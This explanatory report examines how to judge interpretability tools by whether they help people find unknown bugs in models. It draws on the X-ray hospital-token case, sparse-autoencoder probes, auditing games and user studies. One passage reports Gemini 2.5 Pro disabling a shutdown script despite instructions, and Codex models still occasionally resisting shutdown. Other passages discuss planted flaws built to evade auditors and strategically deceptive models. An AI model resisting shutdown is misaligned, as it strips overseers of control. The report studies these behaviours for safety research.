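# Testing interpretability tools by whether they help people find unknown bugs in AI models

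## What interpretability tools are, and what counts as finding an unknown bug

An interpretability tool is a method that gives a person or a program information about why an AI model behaves as it does, beyond the model's ordinary outputs. Such tools are needed because of how modern AI is made. Most models are neural networks, and a training process adjusts their many numerical settings until they do well on a large set of examples. Developers design this process but not the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they don't understand those mechanisms, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

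In this report, a bug is a systematic behaviour of a model that its developers did not intend and would want to change. Developers usually check a model on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training, but a model can score well on one and still have a serious bug. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, lists as one of the main advantages of interpretability that it lets people search a model for flaws in an open-ended way.

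If that is the advantage, an obvious way to judge a tool is to give someone a model with a bug they haven't been told about and measure how much the tool helps them find it. But "find" and "unknown" can each mean several things. A case from radiology helps distinguish these meanings.

### The X-ray classifier

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from hospitals not used in training. The training images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the outside images came from a patient-care network in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a neural network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. An AUC of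 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the gap probably came from differences between the hospitals' patients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so anything in an image that identified the hospital was also a strong clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images. Their heatmaps of its predictions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. These tokens often differed between sites.

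From here on, the running example is a simplified version of this case, in which a pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's marker instead of the lung. In the real case, the heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, not from the one that diagnosed pneumonia. The token also wasn't the only clue to the hospital. The heatmaps divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

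Other medical classifiers have picked up similar shortcuts. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, cite models for detecting collapsed lungs that relied on the chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, and so tended to fail on patients without one. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, attributed poor accuracy on X-rays from unfamiliar sources partly to differences between X-ray machines. The problem has persisted since the 2018 study. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) starts from the observation that strong internal results often fail to carry over to other sites.

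### The main kinds of tool

Saliency methods, also called feature attribution, mark the parts of an input that most influenced the model's output. The heatmaps above are an example. For the simplified classifier, the heatmap would ideally show a bright patch over the token.

Feature synthesis creates new inputs that trigger a chosen response in the model, such as "pneumonia". The program starts with noise or an ordinary picture and changes it step by step to make that response as strong as it can. If token-like shapes then appear in the corner, the investigator has a hint without needing to get it from a real X-ray.

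Other tools group a model's errors. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a set of examples that share some attribute. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method turns each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs lie close together, then looks for clusters where the model does badly and describes each one in words. For the X-ray classifier, a good description would be something like "pneumonia patients without a Mount Sinai token". *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to text and has a human annotator confirm whether a given error belongs to the group.

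White-box tools read or change a model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. The remaining white-box tools work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits these activations into many features, few of which are active at once. A person or another model then labels a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. For example, one feature might respond to metal tokens.

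Researchers developed the next two tools for language models, so we now replace the classifier with a language model that takes in an X-ray and writes a report. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run the model under study on a prompt, copy its activations, insert them at placeholder positions in a second prompt, which goes to the oracle, and add a question in plain English. In their example, the model under study is trained to play Taboo, giving the user hints towards a secret word, such as "tree", without ever using it, and the investigator asks the oracle for the word. With the X-ray model, the investigator could ask which hospital the image came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding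 text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the investigator could have learned as much by reading the text.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without the user having to ask a question. One model turns the activation into a text description, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair to minimise the squared distance $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat{h}$. This method is attractive because nobody has to supply correct descriptions, but its weakness is that the objective doesn't require the text to be true.

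The alternative to all of these is black-box prompting, which means giving the model many different inputs and reading its outputs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe several refinements in *AuditBench*, a benchmark for investigations of this kind. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In another refinement, a helper model writes a diverse batch of prompts so that the investigator doesn't have to think of them all. The equivalent for the X-ray classifier is to paint over the token and run the image again. Black-box prompting takes little effort and needs no theory of what happens inside the model, so a tool that needs access to the internals has to work better to be worth the trouble.

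### Noticing, locating, explaining, fixing

Zech and colleagues did four tasks that people tend to group together as "finding a bug", using a different method for each. They noticed that something was wrong without an interpretability tool, because the score dropped on outside data from Indiana. They used heatmaps to locate a likely source.

To investigate the cause, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai (9.9% of its patients, against 0.1% at the NIH), the trained network scored 0.899 on internal images and 0.641 on images from Indiana. When both hospitals had the same rate, the scores were 0.739 and 0.732. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores have wide margins of error, but the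 pattern fits the idea that the network uses which hospital an image came from to the extent that this predicts the disease.

The balanced set is also a possible fix. It lowers the internal score from 0.899 to 0.739, though presumably much of that drop comes from the network losing the shortcut.

Succeeding at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. An engineer who had only the heatmaps might have painted out every token and assumed the problem was fixed. But some 36 of the 49 regions revealed the hospital, so a classifier would very likely have kept using the others. Sharkey and colleagues similarly separate describing what a part of a network does from validating that description, and treat an untested explanation as a hypothesis.

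Different tools therefore also suit different tasks. Slice discovery mostly helps people notice possible bugs. A saliency map can locate the token in an image that somebody already finds suspicious, but it gives little help in choosing which of 100,000 images to suspect. A claim that a tool "helps find bugs" is hard to assess without knowing which task the investigator had to do and how much of the work somebody else had already done.

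### Unknown to whom?

A bug can be unknown to the investigator but known to someone else. For example, an experimenter could deliberately train the X-ray classifier to rely on the token, then give it to a colleague without mentioning this. This is a planted bug. It may be a trojan, in which a specific feature of the input, the trigger, causes a wrong output, or an odd behavior in a language model that investigators then try to identify in an auditing game.

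A bug can also be unknown in the sense that the available test data contain no instance of it. Suppose that next year a hospital starts to use a new token, which the classifier happens to treat like Mount Sinai's. No heatmap over today's images will show this, because none of today's images has the new token in it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, press this point against every tool that depends on a dataset: such a tool can reveal a trigger only if the trigger is already somewhere in the data. That is their main reason for interest in feature synthesis. (The original hospital shortcut was hidden in a different way. The clues were there in the internal test images, but on those images the shortcut mostly led to the right answer, so the test score rewarded it.)

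Some bugs are unknown to everyone. Zech and colleagues came across something close to one. A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so any classifier trained there could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers found out how the network told the departments apart only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours, a difference nobody had planted or been looking for.

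These senses of "unknown" overlap and are easy to confuse. A trojan whose trigger appears nowhere in the test data is unknown to the investigator and absent from the data, but the experimenter who planted it knows about it. For people deciding whether to release a model, interpretability is worth having because of the bugs that nobody knows about, which are also the hardest to design an experiment around.

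### The missing answer key

When a bug is unknown, there is no established answer to check a tool's findings against. If a tool points to a token in a classifier that nobody has studied before, it may be right, or it may have produced a story that is merely plausible. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation really encodes. The problem is worse when the tool finds nothing, because either the classifier is sound or the tool missed the bug, and there is no way to count the misses.

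One way around this is to plant the bug. The experimenter then has the ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the investigation, and can use it to score an investigator's conclusion and count misses as well as hits. However, planted bugs are less realistic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026), for example, addresses the concern that the usual ways of planting a behaviour make it unrealistically easy to find.

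The other way is to let the investigator look for natural bugs, which arose in ordinary training, and to confirm each one after somebody reports it. With the X-ray classifier, the experimenter covers the token, or moves it to another patient's image, and checks whether the prediction changes. For language models, the pipeline in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Realism is much less of a worry with natural bugs. But the experiment tests only reported bugs, so it can measure the share of reports that are confirmed, not the number of bugs that went unreported.

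Even when researchers plant a bug in a model, their list of its bugs can be incomplete. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a network they have trained to fail on one slice of the data may also fail on others they did not intend. A tool that identifies one of those other slices has found a real fault, but scoring it strictly against the planted bugs would count the finding as an error. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated models, which make extra mistakes on the chosen slice and make the rest at random.

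Even when the ground truth is known, how often investigators find the right answer with the tool means little without a baseline, which is how often the same investigators find it without the tool. Zech and colleagues' paper shows why such comparisons matter. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861 on the joint test set, which makes the trained network's 0.931 much weaker evidence that the network could detect pneumonia from the images.

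Uplift is the investigator's success with the tool minus success without it, under the same budget:

$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{with tool}} - p_{\text{baseline}}$$

If 8 of 20 engineers identify the token with heatmaps and 6 of 20 do so without them (these numbers are invented), the uplift from heatmaps is 10 percentage points, not 40. The budget clause matters because using a tool takes time. Sheshadri and colleagues fix the budget by having an AI agent investigate each model through ordinary chat, then again with one extra tool, with the same limit on how much it can write and the same ten guesses at the end. Under a fixed budget, uplift can be negative, because an engineer who spends the afternoon on uninformative heatmaps can't use that time to paint over corners.

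## The argument for judging tools by tasks

Measuring uplift makes sense only if an interpretability tool ought to help people do something, and researchers have often not held tools to that standard. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that many papers declare a model interpretable without justifying the claim, and that people want interpretability for varied and sometimes conflicting reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) raised the concern that the field had strayed from the needs of real problems. More recently, Barez (2026) wrote in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods explain a good deal about models' internals but rarely connect that understanding to action.

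The argument for judging tools by tasks goes roughly like this:

1. People build interpretability tools in order to do something with them, such as find bugs.
2. A convincing explanation or a good score on a proxy doesn't show that a tool helps anyone do it.
3. Experimenters can measure whether it helps, by setting people the task with and without the tool.
4. So they should judge tools this way, and compare each one with the best other way of doing the task.

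### What the tools are for

Not every system needs an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the example of software that sorts mail by postal code. People use such systems without asking for reasons, either because mistakes do little harm or because they know the problem well enough to trust the results. Explanations become necessary when the problem's formulation is incomplete, meaning developers care about something they haven't managed to write into the training objective or the tests.

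Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which people can quantify. The X-ray classifier had both problems. Its scores from Indiana were uncertain, and more images would have reduced that uncertainty. Its use of the hospital marker was a case of incompleteness, because the objective rewarded correct diagnoses but did not require the classifier to reach them in a way that would work at another hospital.

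If explanations are a means to an end, other methods may serve the same end. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that a medical model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it threatens efforts to make sure the model works on new patients or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Explaining the model is one strategy for achieving these goals. Grote also considers reliabilism (roughly, trusting a model because of its track record) and building models that are interpretable by design. For the X-ray classifier, labelled images from another hospital were enough to reveal the problem without heatmaps.

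One objection is that accurate knowledge of a mechanism has value of its own. One motive for interpretability that Räuker and colleagues list is "microscope AI", which means studying a network that is good at some task to learn about the task. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that knowing why a model behaves as it does is already a way of evaluating it, since it can reveal a faulty mechanism behind a correct output. A classifier that gets the diagnosis right by reading the token has such a mechanism.

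This objection limits the argument more than it refutes it. Someone who offers a tool for scientific discovery doesn't have to show that it finds bugs, but they do if they say it will help decide whether a model is safe to release. Even a tool used for science needs some test. Lee and colleagues require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and predicting what the model will do next is itself a small task.

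### Convincing explanations and good scores

Räuker and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence people offer for a tool. Suppose feature synthesis produces an image that strongly activates a neuron in the X-ray classifier, and the image contains a blob in one corner. The evidence is weakest if a person just looks at the blob and says that the neuron detects tokens. It is somewhat better if the person predicts, for example, that the neuron will respond more to X-rays with a token than to those without, and then tests the prediction. Räuker and colleagues still consider this less than ideal, because the end goal is for people to do something useful with the result, such as diagnose or repair the model.

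They also criticise cherry-picking. Many papers present only a method's most successful applications, often on toy models. This leads readers to overestimate the method and favours methods that can explain only simple parts of a network. They propose testing methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary.

A numerical score may measure the wrong thing, even if it seems to avoid the need for human judgement. Researchers often judge SAEs by how well they rebuild the activations they split up. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this measure on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their rebuilt versions captured about 71% of the variation in the data (the "explained variance"). A fairly good score for rebuilding activations apparently doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features.

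Google DeepMind's interpretability team had this problem with SAEs, which it spent much of 2024 working on. The SAEs' approximation error kept falling, but the team couldn't say what a lower, non-zero error meant, or how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, the team says it would have progressed faster had it measured its progress on tasks.

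### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, a tool's intended users do the job they would use it for, or a shortened version of that job. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is doctors making diagnoses. For the X-ray classifier, the users would be the engineers who have to approve the model before a hospital uses it. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to measure, as a baseline, how much an explanation written by another human helps.

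In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task that preserves the essence of the real one. It costs less because lay people can take part. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would change it. An engineer can run the classifier to get its output for an X-ray, so skill at predicting outputs is useful only if it also helps the engineer spot a bad rule. Counterfactual simulation is closer to debugging, because a participant who answers "move the token to the other corner" has more or less found the bug.

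Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal measure, such as how sparse a model is, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. For heatmaps, this could mean counting the bright regions and preferring the map with the fewest, on the theory that people find it easier to read. A map with one bright patch over the token would then get the best score, but it would be misleading, because the token was only one of many clues to the hospital.

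Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such proxies once experiments with people have validated the measure, or when a method is too immature to justify the expense of a human study. They leave open the hard question of which proxies suit which real tasks. They suggest filling in a large table, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. In one of their examples, a cell records how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, researchers could use patterns in the table to predict which method would suit a new task. But every cell requires an experiment in a real application, so the table would be very expensive to make.

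More practically, they advise that the evaluation should match the claim. If a paper claims only a better way to optimise some measure of interpretability, a functionally-grounded test is enough. If it claims to help engineers find bugs, the test should involve engineers, or something close to them, looking for bugs.

A benchmark with known answers isn't necessarily a test of this kind. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions, including arithmetic, string edits and factual look-ups. AI systems try inputs and read the outputs to work out what each function does. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. A system might try Japan, Mexico and Peru, notice that the result for Peru is odd, and investigate further. The best system, an AI agent that chose its own inputs, failed to describe 48%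 of the functions adequately.

Descriptions by language models tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. This is a problem for bug-finding because a bug is often a local detail, like the South American exception. But *FIND* doesn't measure bug-finding. It presents each function separately, so nobody has to decide where in a large model to look, and for the numeric functions the system is instructed to report any corrupted interval. The functions are also black boxes, so the benchmark can't show whether access to a model's internals would have helped.

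### Hiding a flaw for someone to find

In their survey, Räuker and colleagues propose a test that comes closer. An adversary implants flaws in a model, and researchers judge tools by how well they help a person find the flaws. Räuker and colleagues hope for an effect like that of ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that drove much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. They suggest public competitions in which some teams plant flaws and others look for them.

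The idea predates the survey, and its fullest form is the auditing game, which has three players. An attacker changes a model so that it violates some specification. An auditor receives the changed model, without the original or any information about what the attacker did, and has to describe the flaw. A judge who knows everything scores the description. The attacker tries to introduce as large a flaw as possible without the auditor finding it, so auditors can't rely on understanding only the easy parts of a model. The game also prevents cherry-picking, because the tool's inventor doesn't choose the examples. Auditors can use any method, and one who only chats with the model can win.

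Any real model has thousands of faults that the attacker did not introduce. An auditor may correctly report one of these, and the judge must then decide how much credit it deserves. A more precise specification helps but probably doesn't remove the problem.

A more general worry is that people will optimise for the benchmark. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" in its reasoning. It could do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and be useless against a model that deceives people strategically. The post advises researchers to keep asking how a tool could do well on the test without achieving the real goal, and to change the test when that happens.

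Interpretability benchmarks are also harder to trust than ImageNet, where people could check the labels by looking at the pictures. Natural bugs come without an answer key and planted ones may be unrealistic, so a small improvement in a score means less here than in image recognition, and researchers still need to look for ways they might be wrong. These problems are a good reason to use several tests and be cautious about rankings, but a weaker reason to have no tests, since judging tools by eye has the same problems and makes them harder to notice. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers Go Up Science* proposed a progress metric for audits, and its author makes a related point in reply to a critic, arguing that the critic's arguments give no basis for treating concrete problems with measurable outcomes differently from those without them.

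### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The demand to beat the best alternative has had its clearest effect on SAE research. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs were useful for a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The task was to detect when a user asks a chat model for something harmful, including when the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training.

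The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. The SAE version could use only a handful of SAE features. The researchers expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with so few features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen.

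The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

A good method can fail a test like this because it was badly implemented. For example, a tool's heatmaps might contain the answer, but an engineer might fail to find the token because the software draws them in pale grey. Smith and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their own SAEs, which they had trained on general text and not on the chat model's conversations. Training some again on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also gave a linear probe the activations as reconstructed by the SAE. It did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information.

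Checks like these can't rule out that a better version will come along, and Smith and colleagues say that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. A task measures the whole package of method, implementation and user. For someone deciding what to use this year, the package is what counts. For someone deciding whether to abandon a line of research, it helps to know whether the answer was in the tool's output and the investigator missed it. (Experiments with AI agents have since measured that gap.)

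The SAEs' one success was a kind of bug-finding. They helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets. This is the same problem as the hospital token, but in text. The team cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs.

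Even this success may not need an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found SAEs promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but then got similar results from simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say this happened repeatedly. They had wanted SAEs to win, but encouraging results disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. When a simple method catches up, the tool still works as well as before, but the task was easier than it looked, so success on it was never strong evidence for the tool.

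### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

After these results, Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority. By late 2025 the team had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the new approach, in which researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then a proxy task that they can study on today's models. Success on the task should make them believe they are closer to the goal. They start with the simplest methods and try complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

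The team's investigation of shutdown resistance is an example. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they needed no white-box tools to get there. According to the post, Palisade found in follow-up work that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown despite this fix.

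Critics replied that this way of working would prevent important discoveries. One commenter on the post argued that people can almost never predict what a breakthrough will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories before they had them. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The team behind the post agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagree about how much, but argues that such work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it.

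The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because researchers can use a task at the end of a project as well as at the start. The post says that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores a question freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. The argument for judging tools by tasks is about what to believe about a tool once it exists, and it doesn't require researchers to choose their projects by tasks. But test results do influence what people work on, as they did at Google DeepMind, so researchers could pass over an idea that needs ten years for one that needs two weeks.

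*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers judge interpretability tools and black-box methods by the same results, even though interpretability tools carry overhead that black-box methods don't. The work that survives is then the work that got good enough results, which may not be the work that produced understanding. This could well be right as a prediction about the field, but it is weaker as an objection to the test, because the overhead matters to anyone who has to check a model before a deadline.

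The SAE results also don't show how well SAEs help people find unknown bugs. In the harmful-intent experiment, the researchers knew what they wanted to detect, and a linear probe trained on thousands of labelled examples beat the SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that other methods do better when there is a clear target. An investigator who doesn't know what the bug is has no labelled examples of it, and so can't train such a probe.

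## User studies: do explanations help people notice a faulty model?

An investigator without labelled examples of a bug may still notice it. For example, an engineer might see from a heatmap that the X-ray classifier is responding to a metal token, and realise that something is wrong. User studies test whether people do this. Researchers give participants a faulty model and some explanations of its predictions, then ask them to judge the model or say where it fails. Much of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns image classifiers, which were far smaller than today's language models.

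### Quality testers for a dog classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted bugs by where they enter the process of making and using a model:

- Data contamination is a defect in the training data. Some images may have the wrong labels, or there may be a spurious correlation, where a feature goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The hospital token is an example.
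- Model contamination is a defect in the model's parameters. For instance, faulty code might reset some of them to random values.
- Test-time contamination is a defect in the inputs that the finished model receives, such as X-rays from a type of machine that was missing from the training data.

They then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. The participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predicted labels and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The question didn't mention any particular bug.

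The heatmaps came from three saliency methods. Gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these measurements over many noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

Participants rated a sound model under normal conditions and four faulty cases. The researchers trained one model on random labels and another on pictures in which each breed always had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. They reset the last layer of a third model. In the fourth case, they ran the sound model on breeds it had never seen.

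The sound model got a median rating of 4 with Gradient and SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Participants rejected the model trained on random labels, with medians of 1 or 2, but they overwhelmingly said this was because its labels were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting the reset model and the unfamiliar-breeds case. People who recognise a breed can spot a wrong label without a heatmap.

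Backgrounds were a harder test because a model that relies on them can still label the pictures correctly. Here the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but some of them recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed in a separate test without participants that saliency methods highlight a background when a classifier relies on it. So the participants probably had the evidence in the heatmaps but were unsure what to do with it.

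Integrated Gradients did particularly badly. Participants who saw its heatmaps gave the model with the background bug an average rating of 3.05 and the sound model about 2.8, according to the full version of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. The heatmaps apparently didn't help them tell the two models apart.

For some bugs, the heatmaps would have given even a careful reader little evidence that anything was wrong. When the researchers mislabelled a training picture, its heatmap looked much like the one from a model that had learned the correct label. Some saliency methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same heatmap after the researchers reset the network's upper layers.

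The study has two weaknesses as a test of uplift. It compared saliency methods with one another and had no group that worked without heatmaps. The researchers also point out that people may have relied on the labels only because they know dogs. Most engineers can't read a chest X-ray, so they couldn't catch a wrong diagnosis by eye. Even if they could, checking labels wouldn't have revealed the token, because the classifier was mostly right on images from its own hospitals.

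### Bugs that participants weren't told about

By 2022 the evidence on explanations seemed contradictory. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, a tool that marks the parts of a picture that mattered to a classifier, to show that one classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Other researchers found that people struggled to use explanations to identify such problems. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) suggested that the results depended on whether people already knew what to look for. In their motivating example, which is close to the X-ray case, a hospital is about to use a model that detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag in the image, and the engineer who has to check the model knows nothing about the tag.

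They planted three kinds of spurious signal in the training data: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model really relied on a signal, they added the signal to images and measured how often the prediction changed. If $c$ is the signal and $j$ is the class it went with in training, the "spurious score" is

$$\Pr\left[f(x + c) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\right]$$

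where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for an image $x$ without the signal. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants again rated a dog classifier from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Each participant saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions.

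SmoothGrad provided the heatmaps. The second tool, TCAV, measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user chooses, such as "floppy ears". The user collects pictures that show the concept, and TCAV finds the direction in the model's activations that separates them from other pictures. It then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. The third tool, influence functions, ranks the training pictures by how much each affected a given prediction.

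The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful explanation should lower the faulty model's rating without changing the sound model's. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV had a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools was effective for people who had not been warned.

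Some explanations did make people hesitate over the faulty model, even without a warning. People who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty one a 3, a statistically significant difference. But a 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and an engineer who feels uneasy about a classifier still hasn't found the token. Influential training pictures lowered the sound model's rating as well, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

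### Confirming a fault and discovering one

A tool can be good for confirming a suspected fault but still fail to reveal an unsuspected one. The user has to make a choice before the tool produces a result, and often has to suspect the fault already to choose well.

A heatmap reveals the hospital token only if the engineer looks at an X-ray that contains the token, asks about the diagnosis that the token goes with, and recognises the bright patch as a problem. With TCAV, somebody has to think of "hospital token" as a concept and collect images of it. An engineer who tests only medical concepts gets scores that look much like a sound model's. Influence functions can show that the training images behind a prediction all contain tokens, but only if the engineer starts from an image with a token and notices what those training images have in common.

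One possible solution is for software to propose the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method called ACE, which cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and was ineffective for the stripes and blur. Another possible solution is a model that predicts from a fixed list of concepts, which a person can read in full. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students read through such a list and marked the concepts they considered spurious. Recognising a bad concept on a list is easier than thinking of it, but the method works only if the token has its own entry.

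*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) tested explanations on a bug that the researchers had planted. They added coughs to the training recordings of a model that classifies emotions in speech, so that the model learned to rely on them. Their explanation method, which marks the moments in a recording that matter most, located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. The paper concludes that the explanations would expose such a problem to a developer who didn't know about it, but the test only compared them with cough positions the researchers already knew. A developer would have to listen to the marked moments, notice that many were coughs, and decide that this was a bug and not an accident of a few recordings. The method also gave the coughs some importance in a model trained on the original recordings.

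Heatmaps can also raise false alarms by highlighting a feature the model ignores, which makes bugs even harder to discover. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the planted tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On dog pictures with a tag, Gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it. An engineer who saw a bright patch over the tag would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. They would have to remove the tag and run the model again to find out, and they could do that without a heatmap.

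*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a way to score types of explanation on how well they do this. Both claims could be true, because an explanation may carry information that separates a faulty model from a sound one and people may still fail to use it. Many of the testers, for example, failed to act on heatmaps that highlighted the background.

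### Where does the model fail?

Asking participants to rate a model also tests bug-finding only indirectly, because they never have to say what the bug is. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked participants to describe the bugs, and used ones that occurred naturally.

One study tested slice discovery, which groups similar inputs on which a model often fails. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand what kind of picture causes trouble. But it only outputs groups of pictures, and a person has to work out what the pictures in each group have in common.

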